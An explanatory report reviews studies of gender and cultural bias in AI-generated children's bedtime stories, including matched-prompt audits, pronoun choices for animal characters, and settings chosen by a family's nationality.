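The team also trained a very small model on TinyStories and examined its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The strongest link between two items ran from the marker that opens a text to the word "once", so the small model had picked up GPT's habit of starting stories with that word. Finke and colleagues did not test whether it also copied the ratio of girls to boys, but the penalty for wrong guesses during training would push it toward the same ratio.

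GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories in the SimpleStories collection from instructions that set each story's topic, theme and style, as well as the first letter and type of its opening word. These instructions made the stories more varied and got rid of most of the "once upon a time" openings. "A girl named Mia" (3.0%) and "a boy named Leo" (2.7%) are now about equally common. But GPT-4o-mini also introduced some new clichés, such as "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of the stories.

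*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bias inheritance" for what happens when a model learns from biased text written by another model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether the bias grows when this is repeated. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. They then had the model write new endings for these biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated the cycle five times.

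After each round, the model chose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse or physician. The researchers scored how much its success at recognising each profession differed between men and women, with zero meaning no difference. The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so it was strengthening associations it already had.

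Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But by the fifth round, the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 32, which a developer would surely notice. The model got better at predicting text, but the researchers measured this on its own increasingly predictable output.

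The result also depends on how the model writes the new text. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. Repeated training on model-written text can amplify a stereotype, but not reliably. The experiment used one small model and no stories, so the size of any effect on a children's companion is unknown.

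### Finding the source of a product's bias

StoryBee sells an AI story generator for children, and its description of the system shows how hard it is for a customer to know what a model has learned from. The company says, "We build from the ground up," but it also says that it starts with a foundation model trained on "everything from novels to news articles" and spends six to eight weeks fine-tuning it on children's content. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the second describes a general model with extra training.

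The company also says that its content team spends about 40 hours a week filtering sources. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 600,000 words in that time. The first OLMo model learned from 2.46 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even if the team filters the children's stories carefully, it can't have checked a general model's pretraining text in the same way.

If a storytelling companion kept making its inventors boys, several parts of the system could be responsible. Sampling is the easiest to test. An engineer can read the probabilities of "he" and "she" before the software picks a word. If they are 0.7 and 0.3 but 84% of the finished stories have male inventors, sampling may have caused the difference. Without access to the probabilities, the engineer can repeat the same request at several temperatures.

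To measure the effect of post-training, researchers need to give the same prompts to the base model and the finished one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which researchers take two open models with different pretraining text and instruction data, then train each on the other's instruction data. A bias that stays with the base model probably comes from pretraining, while one that moves with the instruction data comes from post-training. The study examined reasoning errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, but the same design would work for gender bias.

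Pretraining is the most expensive part to test. Counting words in the training text can reveal a correlation, but showing cause means changing the text and training the model again. Yahia and colleagues could compare 25 mixtures of text because other researchers had already trained a small model on each. Few organisations could afford to train a large commercial model that many times. Looking inside a finished model isn't enough to show cause either, because the model may contain information that doesn't affect the story. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) tests whether this happens with the gender of the child who will receive the story.

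The skew could also come from a product's standing instructions, its story themes, or fine-tuning on children's books. Parents and outside researchers can usually see only the finished stories. They can count the boys and girls and show that a bias exists, but they can't tell which part of the system to fix. StoryBee could narrow down the cause by naming its foundation model and publishing the results of the same requests with and without its fine-tuning.

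## How stories differ when written for a daughter or a son

Researchers can test a story generator from the outside by sending it two requests that differ in one detail and comparing the stories. These paired requests are called matched prompts. A test that uses them to generate many stories and measure the differences is called an audit.

*Once Upon a Bias*, by four researchers at the University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka, describes an audit of bedtime stories written by language models. Each request named a storyteller, the family's country of origin and the child's gender, and asked for a story of 100 to 200 words. Sixteen models each wrote five stories for every combination of 35 countries, 12 storytellers and two genders, for a total of 67,200. The team removed 4,327 refusals, errors and fragments, leaving 62,873 stories.

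The paper calls these "daughter" and "son" requests, but its printed template puts the gender just before the word "child", so the prompts probably said "my female child" or "my male child". Few parents talk like that, and the phrase may draw more attention to gender than "my daughter" would. Some combinations are even less natural, such as a family doctor telling a bedtime story to "my male child".

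The request specifies the listener's gender, which may differ from the hero's. A model may assume that a girl wants a heroine, but the team counted words across the whole story, regardless of which character they described. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues instead varied the main character's gender and found 55% more appearance-related details when the character was a girl.

### How the audit measures a difference

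The team's software looked up each story's words in published dictionaries that cover agency (acting and achieving), communion (caring and belonging), career, family, and traits such as sociability. It skipped negated words, so "not kind" would not count as kind. It then calculated how often each category appeared per 1,000 tokens (roughly words, since punctuation is excluded).

| Category | Daughters' stories | Sons' stories | Change for sons |
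|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that compares only stories with the same language model, country and storyteller.

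To compare two rates, the researchers use a log-rate ratio, the natural logarithm of the sons' rate divided by the daughters' rate:

agency: ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) = ln(1.085) = 0.082

communion: ln(46.00 ÷ 49.33) = ln(0.932) = −0.070

Zero means no difference, and a positive number means the words are more common in sons' stories. With logarithms, a doubling (0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are equally far from zero, so the researchers can subtract one ratio from another. They call the result recipient stereotype alignment:

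alignment = 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

The alignment of 0.152 is the natural logarithm of about 1.16, which means sons' stories have about 16% more agency words for every communion word than daughters' stories do (0.758 compared with 0.652). The matched comparison gives nearly the same alignment, 0.151, with a 95% range of 0.141 to 0.161.

Alignment can mislead if read alone, because it describes only the balance between two groups of words. Words for high sociability and words for low sociability were both rarer in sons' stories, but words for low sociability dropped slightly more. The alignment was therefore positive (0.031), which makes sons' stories look more sociable.

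The gaps between sons' and daughters' stories are mostly larger for traits than for agency and communion. Sons' stories had more words about being assertive and able, and fewer about being sociable. Words for high morality were about equally common in both. Words for low morality were 19% more common in sons' stories, which might mean more villains or more naughty heroes, but the word counts can't show which.

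The career figure is unreliable because its dictionary has only eight entries. These appeared 320 times in more than 62,000 stories, and three of the models never used any of them.

### Models, countries and storytellers

One of the 16 models, the smallest Llama, produced too few usable stories to judge. The other 15 all had a higher ratio of agency to communion in stories for sons. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Mistral 7B, which had the smallest estimate, at 0.025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 0.402, which means a ratio about 49% higher for sons.

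Two models can have similar scores for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words for both. Instructing both models to make girls more active would therefore target a difference that is barely present in GPT-4.1's stories.

Overall alignment stayed positive in all five repeated runs for all 15 models. GPT-4.1's ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, though its agency gap was so close to zero that it changed sign from one run to the next.

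When the researchers pooled results across models, sons' stories had more agency words and fewer communion words than daughters' stories for all 35 countries. Sons' stories had 0.4% more agency words when the request mentioned the Philippines and 16% more when it mentioned Iran. They had 1.6% fewer communion words for India and 13% fewer for Japan. Some individual models reversed the pattern for some countries. These figures describe how models respond to a country's name in an English request, not how Iranian or Japanese parents tell stories.

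The storyteller's gender made little difference to the main result when the researchers compared mothers with fathers, grandmothers with grandfathers, older sisters with older brothers, and aunts with uncles. Sons' stories had 7.5% more agency words than daughters' when the storyteller was female and 9.6% more when the storyteller was male, and the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

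Sociability was an exception. Sons' stories had 11% fewer sociable words than daughters' stories when the storyteller was female and 18% fewer when the storyteller was male. The gap was largest for fathers, at 22%. A father using one of these models may therefore get less friendly stories for his son than the mother would, though friendliness here is measured only by counting words.

### Half a word per story

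Based on the published totals, the average story was about 186 words long. Stories for daughters had roughly 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, while stories for sons had 6.5 and 8.6. Someone reading a single story at bedtime would not notice differences this small.

If the counts vary only by chance around these averages, a son's story would contain more agency words than a daughter's half the time, fewer about 39% of the time, and the same number the rest of the time. A parent would have to read about 185 pairs of stories to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Real stories probably vary more, so a parent would likely need more pairs.

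Over a year of nightly stories, a son would hear about 190 more agency words and about 230 fewer communion words than a daughter, out of about 68,000 words. Random differences between stories average out with repetition, so a brother and sister with the same app would reliably hear slightly different language. The bias doesn't get stronger, since the ratio is still 16% higher after a thousand stories.

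A difference of this size could matter, mainly because it runs in the same direction in nearly every model, so parents can't easily avoid it by switching products. But it is much smaller than some differences between models, which parents never see. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 2.7 times as many agency words as GPT-OSS 20B. The model parents choose could therefore affect how much agency language a girl hears far more than her gender does. The audit involved no children, so it can't show whether either difference affects them.

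### What readers noticed

To check whether the word counts reflected something readers would recognise, the team had three people compare 50 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair had the same model, country and storyteller. The readers scored which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family, from −2 to +2, and their scores agreed fairly well. All three were aged 18 to 25, had engineering backgrounds and spoke Sinhala as their first language, so readers elsewhere might judge the stories differently.

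The ratings and the word counts correlated at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, where the 95% range included zero. The correlations for family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were weaker. With 50 pairs, the data neither establish nor rule out a moderate link for agency.

This weakens half of the headline result. The audit gives good evidence that daughters' stories contain more warmth and caring, because readers noticed it too, but much weaker evidence that sons' stories have more active characters. The 13% gap in ability words may not reflect any difference in the plots. A sentence about a girl who ties three ropes together and crosses a ravine describes problem-solving, but it may contain no words from the dictionary. Dictionaries can also overcount, as one did when it counted "bake" towards agency in fairy tales.

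Alignment had a correlation of 0.49 with the readers' scores for agency minus communion, a stronger correlation than for agency alone. Communion probably accounts for much of that.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the same 50 pairs. Its agreement with the readers was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so a company would still need people to read its stories to learn how readers perceive them.

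### Looking inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns every word of a request into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The team examined the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 28 layers, to see where the model stored the child's gender and whether that information shaped the story.

A simple program was trained to predict the child's gender from the model's hidden state at the end of the request. On countries it had not seen in training, it was right at least 99.75% of the time at each of the three layers tested. This isn't very surprising, since the request explicitly includes the child's gender.

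The harder question is whether the model uses that information at that point. To find out, the team ran a swap:

1. They gave the model a request for a son's story and recorded the hidden state at the last word.
2. They gave it the matching request for a daughter's story, but replaced the hidden state at the last word with the son's.
3. They let the model write the story and counted the agency and communion words.
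4. They repeated this with a random change of the same size in place of the son's hidden state.

They also ran the swap in the other direction, putting a son's hidden state into a daughter's story. If the swapped state controlled the wording, this should have made the story more like a son's than the random change did. Without any swap, this model's stories for sons had about 5 more agency words and 9 fewer communion words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters, so there was a clear difference for the swap to reduce.

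None of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable effect. In the comparison closest to significance, daughters' stories gained 1.4 communion words per 1,000 after receiving a son's hidden state, although they were expected to lose some.

The experiment found where the child's gender could be read in the model, but not where it affects the story. It must have an effect somewhere, because the requests differ only in gender and the stories differ consistently. The swap changed one layer at one word and left the rest of the request alone, so the model could still use "female" or "male" each time it generated a new word. Editing a single hidden state is unlikely to remove the bias, at least in this model.

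### When the request names a trait

Parents can ask for a story about someone caring or reckless without mentioning the child's gender. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) tested prompts like this in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. They adapted the prompt behind TinyStories and collected 148,082 stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Some versions of the prompt asked only for a simple story, while others added one, two or six attributes that psychologists have linked to men or women, such as "aggressive" or "empathetic".

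The researchers counted male and female words and names in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. When the request specified no attribute, GPT-4o's stories had a gap of 0.43, or about 72% male words and 28% female. Three other models had similar gaps, and the smallest model, which also wrote the worst stories, was nearly even. The phrase counts from TinyStories had pointed towards more girls, so a small change in the request or the model can evidently reverse the balance.

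Adding any single attribute cut GPT-4o's gap to 0.28, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that naming attributes reduces the bias towards males. But the requests with attributes also required the story to be "about humans", and the plain request did not. Printed children's stories about people have a much more even mix of male and female leads than those about animals, so this instruction could have caused some or all of the reduction.

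The male share of gendered words also varied with the kind of attribute. In GPT-4o's stories, it was about 15 percentage points higher with a stereotypically masculine attribute than with a feminine one. The difference was about 18 points in the largest DeepSeek model and under 2 in the smallest.

The published shifts from each model's starting point are less trustworthy. For the smallest model, the average gap rose by 0.23 when the request included one attribute, but the rises for feminine and masculine attributes were only 0.03 and 0.06. The average and the group figures can't both be right, because those two groups make up nearly all the attributes. The study's other main result is that 60% of the time, stories shifted in the direction psychologists would predict, compared with 50% for guessing, and this figure depends on the same starting points.

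The labels are also debatable, since Masoudian and colleagues count "resilient" and a happy ending as feminine and a bad ending as masculine. Their method doesn't identify which character has a trait, so a story about an aggressive girl who frightens three boys would register as mostly male. Still, the contrast between masculine and feminine attributes suggests that a parent who never mentions gender can nudge the model towards a boy or a girl just by describing a personality.

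### Why a short bias test is a poor substitute

A developer choosing a model for a children's product might skip the audit and look up the model's score on a standard bias test. Many of these tests are very short. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked whether one of them predicts bias in longer writing.

In the short test, the researchers gave the model an opening such as "carpenter is" and measured how likely it was to continue with a male or a female word. In the long test, they asked it to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a carpenter and recorded whether most of the pronouns were male or female. They did this for 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. They also had the models write profiles of imaginary software users and exercises for people learning English.

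They scored each test in three ways. Suppose that a model makes 70% of carpenters men and 70% of nurses women.

- Neutrality is the average distance from an even split. Both jobs are 70:30, so the score is 0.4.
- Skew is the overall lean towards men. The two jobs cancel out, so the score is 0.
- Stereotype is the lean towards the expected gender. Both jobs lean that way, so the score is 0.4.

If the model made 70% of carpenters and 70% of nurses men, the neutrality score would still be 0.4, but the skew score would be 0.4 and the stereotype score 0. A model can therefore look unbiased on one score and biased on another for the same task.

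The researchers ranked seven models by bias on the short test and in each of three kinds of long text. For bedtime stories, the correlations between the two rankings were −0.07 for neutrality, 0.57 for skew and 0.36 for stereotype. The average correlation across all three kinds of text was 0.12. The model ranked least biased on the short test was never the least biased in the corresponding long text.

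With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the 0.57 for skew falls short but might still reflect a real link. Lum and colleagues have shown that nobody should rely on the short test, but not that it is worthless.

There is good reason to expect the short test and the stories to give different results. After "carpenter is", the model has little information except the job. In a story, it has to invent a child, usually with a name, and the instruction to write for bedtime adds the conventions of a genre. The short test is also sensitive to wording. When the researchers tried ten versions of each request on the Llama 2 models, scores varied more on the short test than within any of the long tasks.

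Longer tests can't substitute for one another either. With two more models included, the rankings for bedtime stories barely correlated with those for user profiles (0.04) or English exercises (0.06). A developer interested in bedtime stories therefore has to test them directly, preferably with the product's own instructions.

### Models that have moved on

Ten of the 16 models in *Once Upon a Bias* date from 2024, and companies have since released successors to several of the others. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month after announcing it would (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can still build products on them until OpenAI shuts them down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as active, alongside the newer Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google's *Gemma 4*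 introduces the successors to the three Gemma models.

The older models still matter to families because anyone who has downloaded a Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma model can keep running it in an app or toy for years. The audit also found no sign that newer models are fairer, since one of the most recent, Sonnet 4.6, had the largest gap.

Nobody can repeat the audit exactly on the latest Claude models, because the Peradeniya team set the temperature to 0.85 and Anthropic no longer lets developers change that setting in those models. If a new audit found a smaller or larger gap, a difference in temperature might explain part of the change.

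## What models do when a character's gender is left open

When a parent asks for a story about a bear without specifying its gender, the model must either choose one or avoid choosing. In English, it can avoid a gender by repeating "the bear" for a few sentences or by using "it" throughout. The neutral default is a model's habit of avoiding gender in either of these ways.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley and colleagues measured this habit in stories about talking animals. They chose animals partly because they expected developers to have paid less attention to them than to occupations such as doctor and flight attendant. Each model received an unfinished line, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and could add up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and it was going to a river, farm, kitchen or store. Six models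 completed every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, producing 23,800 stories.

A program called FastCoref then identified which pronouns referred to the animal, so that a "she" for a passing farmer would not be counted as the bear's. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories, feminine in 2.2%, and "it" in 38.2%. In the other 19%, it had no pronoun. Singular "they" appeared twice.

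Even the 2.2% figure for feminine stories may be too high. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, a fifth of those that FastCoref had labelled feminine were neutral or had no pronoun. If that error rate holds for all 513 feminine stories, the true number is about 410, or 1.7%.

### Two ways to count the missing girls

The last column of this table leaves out the neutral stories and gives the feminine share of the rest.

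| Who completed the line | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
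| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The models gave a gender to 10,186 animals, and 513 of them (5%) were female. When people completed almost the same line, about 25% of the animals they gave a gender to were female.

The share of all stories with a female character shows how often a child would meet one. It falls when a model uses "it" more, even if the model otherwise picks "he" and "she" equally often. The female share of gendered animals leaves out the stories that use "it", so it shows which gender a model favors when it assigns one. OLMo 3 and GPT-5.1 have similar shares of female characters across all stories (3.2% and 1.8%), but their shares among gendered animals are far apart, and OLMo 3's is close to people's.

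In the river stories, the models gave a gender to 34.4% of animals and 53.2% of people. About one in four gendered people was female, which is 13.4% of all people. At the same ratio, 8.7% of all animals would have been female, but only 2.8% were. By this estimate, a bit under half of the gap between animals and people comes from the models leaving animals without a gender more often. The rest comes from the models making nearly every gendered animal male.

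The results in the table count against the paper's argument that relying on neutrality makes gender bias worse. The two most neutral models, OLMo 3 and Mistral, have the highest and lowest feminine shares. The two least neutral, Gemini and GPT-5.1, produced the most male characters. Six models are too few to establish a firm pattern, but there is no sign here that a model has to write fewer female characters in order to call more characters "it".

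The results by animal better support the paper's argument, because the models were most often neutral about birds and cats, the two animals that people were most inclined to make female. In the river stories, the models left 99% of birds and 89% of cats gender-neutral, but only 36% of dogs, while people left 43% of dogs neutral.

Across all four settings, dogs were male in 66.6% of stories and female in 19 out of 3,400. Bears were male in 62.3% of stories and female in eight. Models rarely gave cats a gender, but when they did, the cat was female about 44% of the time, and cats made up 53% of all female characters. Without cats, the female share of gendered animals drops from 5% to 2.5%.

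The researchers included the kitchen because it might lead to more female characters, but it led to fewer than the river did (1.8% versus 2.8%).

### Adults, and the books they grew up with

The human answers come from a survey that Walsh, senior author of *Neutrality Bites*, ran with the data journalism site The Pudding. According to The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), the team told people the study was about "predictive tendencies" so that they wouldn't think about gender. Each person got a line about one of the seven animals, always on its way to the river, and 1,327 people completed theirs.

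The survey respondents were volunteers who found it through The Pudding's social media and email and had a chance to win merchandise. Of those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 were men and 46 were non-binary. Readers of data essays may well think about gender more than most adults do. If so, the general public would write fewer female animals, and the models would look less unusual by comparison. The respondents were also filling in a survey rather than making up a story for a child.

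People wrote only river stories, so only the models' river stories give a fair comparison. The paper's claim that models were six times less likely than people to write a female character is based on the models' stories from all four settings. In the river stories alone, the models were a little under five times less likely to do so, and they also wrote fewer male characters than people did.

To stay neutral, people most often repeated the animal's name (26%), followed by using "it" (17%) and "they" (3%). Across all settings, the models used "it" more than twice as often as people did and repeated the name less.

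Neither habit is common in printed books. For the same article, The Pudding's team read about 300 popular picture books with humanlike animals, roughly 30 for each decade since 1950 plus some older classics. They chose books by number of ratings on Goodreads, so the sample reflects the books families know now. Of more than 800 animal characters, 66.1% were called "he", 31.3% were called "she" and only about 2% were called "it".

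Among the 13 animals that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female. More than 90% of frogs and wolves were male, according to the University of Washington (2026), where Walsh works. Pigs were mostly male until around 2000, when *Olivia* and then the Elephant & Piggie books introduced several female leads.

The Pudding points out that it's easier to avoid gender in a few sentences than in a whole book, and the same applies to models. A story generator that writes ten pages may have to settle on a pronoun, and three-sentence completions don't show which one it would pick. When GeekWire (2026) asked Google's Storybook feature for stories about a bear, a bird and a cat, all three characters were male. Three stories can't establish a rate, but the male bird is notable because the six models in the study kept birds gender-neutral 96% of the time.

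### Where the neutral default comes from

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while the older GPT-4o made 40% male. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, so Finkley and colleagues infer that something later, most likely post-training, caused the difference. They accept that differences in pretraining data or design could also be responsible. "We can only poke at them from the outside," Walsh told the University of Washington, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model for outsiders to check which explanation is right.

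*Why are all the bears boys?*, from Seattle's Child, suggests that the bias may be getting worse, but two models from one developer are too few to show a trend.

An older study that used a human character offers more direct evidence that models avoid assigning a gender. In spring 2023, for *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing for a biographical sketch of Riley, who was bullied in high school, without giving Riley's gender. He repeated the request about 50 times with each. Riley was "they" in 90 responses, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12. Another 52 had no pronouns, or almost none, and in one of them Riley "locked Rileyself in the bathroom".

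Gillespie thinks this is almost certainly the result of companies intervening to avoid a sensitive subject. That seems right, since hardly anyone writes "Rileyself", so the tools probably didn't learn it from their training text. Bard supplied nearly all of the "he" and "she" responses, while ChatGPT and Bing's "balanced" mode mostly used "they" and Bing's "creative" mode avoided pronouns. Training text alone also seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between two modes of one product.

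Calling a bird "it" is weaker evidence that a company intervened. English speakers often call real animals "it", so a model could have learned this from encyclopedias and news reports in pretraining. Walsh's hypothesis that companies use neutrality to avoid bias is plausible, but a company that trained its model to be careful about people might not have considered animal characters such as bears.

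Models don't default to men in every kind of story. Gillespie also asked for a story about someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal. The person was a woman in 195 of 200 responses. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of the stories, depending on the model, and sometimes more. The ten models included GPT-4o, which made only 2.8% of its talking animals female.

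Part of the contrast may come from the prompt. Chen and colleagues told the models to give the main character's full name, and it's hard to name someone without suggesting a gender, so the models could hardly use the neutral option they chose for most of the animals.

They too suspect post-training, because GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model without it, made 82% of its main characters male. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. The OLMo 3 comparison by Gadhia and colleagues is a cleaner test. Post-training made women more common in those stories about workers, but in nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would predict.

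OLMo 3 is also the most neutral model in the animal study. Testing the line about the bear on the version from each stage of training could show when "it" becomes the usual pronoun. Until someone runs that test, the role of post-training in the animal stories remains an inference.

### Whether "it" leaves room for a girl

In *The Rabbit Listened*, a 2018 picture book in The Pudding's collection, a rabbit referred to as "it" sits beside an unhappy child called Taylor. Girls, boys and children who feel like neither can all imagine being that rabbit. A neutral character also avoids stereotypes such as the girl who stays at home to bake while her brother goes exploring. In Chen and colleagues' stories, by contrast, women were in the majority, but the ranking of jobs from most female to most male still followed people's stereotypes.

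Finkley and colleagues support gender-neutral language in general, and Walsh told Seattle's Child that neutrality "seems like a good thing—on the surface". But they object that the models did not replace male and female characters with neutral ones equally. A child would meet about 19 male animals for every female one, along with many called "it". They also think "it" can make a character seem more like an object. They want developers to aim for a more even mix of genders, with some ambiguity left in.

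Feather Flores, an editor at Atheneum Books for Young Readers quoted by Books for Keeps, objects on literary grounds. She finds animals useful for fable and satire, but thinks that removing the ways people experience the world as humans doesn't usually produce the most moving stories.

Gillespie argues that users can't be relied on to ask for a different character, because people tend to accept whatever a tool gives them first and may not realise that there was a choice. He also argues that it matters for children outside a group to see it represented, which they won't if only its members ask. This means a boy has as much reason as his sister to hear a bedtime story about a female bear.

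The disagreement about "it" depends on what children imagine when they hear the word. If they picture half of the neutral animals as female, about 31% of all the animals in the models' stories would be female in their minds, the same as in popular picture books. If they picture every neutral animal as male, the figure stays at 2%.

The best-known evidence supports the second possibility. In *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987) recorded ten mothers looking at picture books with their toddlers. The mothers gave a gender to 49 animals that the pictures left neutral, and made 46 of them male. One of the few exceptions was a large duck pictured with two smaller ones, which one mother called "Mrs. Duck". In a second study, 36 mothers talked about bears drawn for the study without clothes, and again mostly made them male. They nearly always called a young bear "he"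 when it was alone, but did so less often when an adult bear was also in the picture.

But these mothers were mostly describing pictures with little or no text, so they had to choose the pronoun themselves. Many people in the 1980s also used "he" for any animal whose sex they didn't know. The researchers couldn't tell whether the mothers thought of the bears as male, although they cite an experiment in which schoolchildren took "he" to mean a boy even when the speaker meant anyone. An AI story supplies the pronoun "it", and a talking toy says that word directly to the child, without a parent choosing what to say. The study can't show how children interpret "it" in these stories.

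Research on children is mixed. *Kids and Girls* cites work finding that young American children tend to see their own gender as the typical person. When asked to choose pictures for a book that would teach an alien about people, they chose pictures of their own gender. This preference weakened with age in girls but not in boys. These findings would support the defenders of "it", at least for preschoolers. But *Testing the Animal=Male Bias Among School Aged Children*, a student research summary by Kamenish, describes an earlier study in which children as young as three tended to call an animal male when nothing indicated its sex. The results may well differ because children imagine animals differently from people.

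An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would read children the same story about a bear, changing only whether the bear is "it", "he", "she" or just "the bear", then ask each child to retell it and say how much the bear is like them. The study should include boys and girls from about three to ten, since the answer may change with age, and several kinds of animal, since results for a bear may differ from those for a cat. Researchers should also record parents reading the "it" version aloud. If girls retell the story with "she", or keep "it" and still see themselves in the bear, the neutral default works as its defenders hope. If most children and parents switch to "he", the 57% of stories that look neutral on the page are in effect mostly stories about boys.

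## How stories change with a family's country, ethnicity or religion

A parent may tell a story generator where the family comes from or what it believes, hoping the story will feel familiar to the child. Rooein and colleagues collected 5,531 bedtime stories to test how models use this information.

A typical request was "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The researchers varied the parent (mother, father or parent) and the child (daughter, son or child). Most requests also gave the family one of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities or six religions. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral answered each request five times between September 2024 and January 2025. This produced 135 stories for each nationality, ethnicity and religion.

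Two annotators, one Italian and one Romanian, read 1,000 of the stories and listed the main character's attributes, such as curly blond hair or generosity. GPT-4o did the same for the rest. It also chose a setting for each story from a fixed list: desert, mountain, water, greenery, a magical place or none. The annotators' lists had an average similarity of 85%, and GPT-4o's lists were 75% similar to theirs. These scores measure closeness in meaning, so two lists can score well without sharing a word. The scores cover only the attributes, not the settings.

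Main characters in stories for girls had 55.26% more attributes related to appearance than those in stories for boys. Such attributes made up about 13% of the total, which suggests roughly 10 in every 100 attributes for boys and 15 or 16 for girls. "Hair" and "gentle" were more typical of stories for daughters, and "adventurous" and "brave" of stories for sons.

These links are weak. The correlation between the word "hair" and a request for a daughter was 0.11. A parent would be unlikely to notice the pattern in one story, as with the half-word differences in *Once Upon a Bias*. Ethnicity had much stronger effects, with a correlation of 0.87 between the word "desert" and a Middle Eastern parent.

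### Deserts for some families, magic for others

The table gives the percentage of stories in each setting for some of the families. Rows may not add up to 100 because some stories had no clear setting.

| Parent described as | Desert | Greenery | Magical place | Mountain | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-Eastern | 76 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Egyptian | 61 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Iraqi | 41 | 13 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
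| Iranian | 16 | 21 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 22 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| German | 0 | 82 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Tajik | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

Stories for families described only as "Middle-Eastern" had more desert settings than stories for families from any single country in the study. Stories for Iranian families had a mixture of settings, which suits a country with forests, mountains and a long coast. Mountain settings are accurate for Tajikistan, but a Tajik child who hears a story every night might like some to be set elsewhere.

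Stories for white children were much more likely to have magical settings, and stories for Middle-Eastern children were much more likely to be set in deserts. Rooein and colleagues suggest that the magical settings for white families come from Western fairy tales. That can't be the whole explanation, because German families got magical settings only 9% of the time, less often than Iranian families did. The model may have used magical settings because "white" doesn't name a place. "Atheist" doesn't name a place either, and atheist families got magical settings 62% of the time.

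The researchers also conclude that stories for non-Western children put far more emphasis on heritage, tradition and family, but their word lists only partly support this. The attribute "heritage" correlated most strongly with Jewish parents (0.48) and African-American parents (0.38), many of whom are Western. It wasn't among the leading attributes for any region. "Ancient" was more common in stories for Middle-Eastern nationalities, and "wisdom" in those for developing countries, but these correlations were below 0.3. Heritage seems to come up at least as readily in stories for minorities in Western countries as in stories for families elsewhere.

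These patterns do not register as unsafe content. Perspective, a standard tool for detecting abusive language, gave the stories an average toxicity score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the words the models associated with particular groups are compliments, such as "noble" for Asian characters and "family-oriented" for Latino ones.

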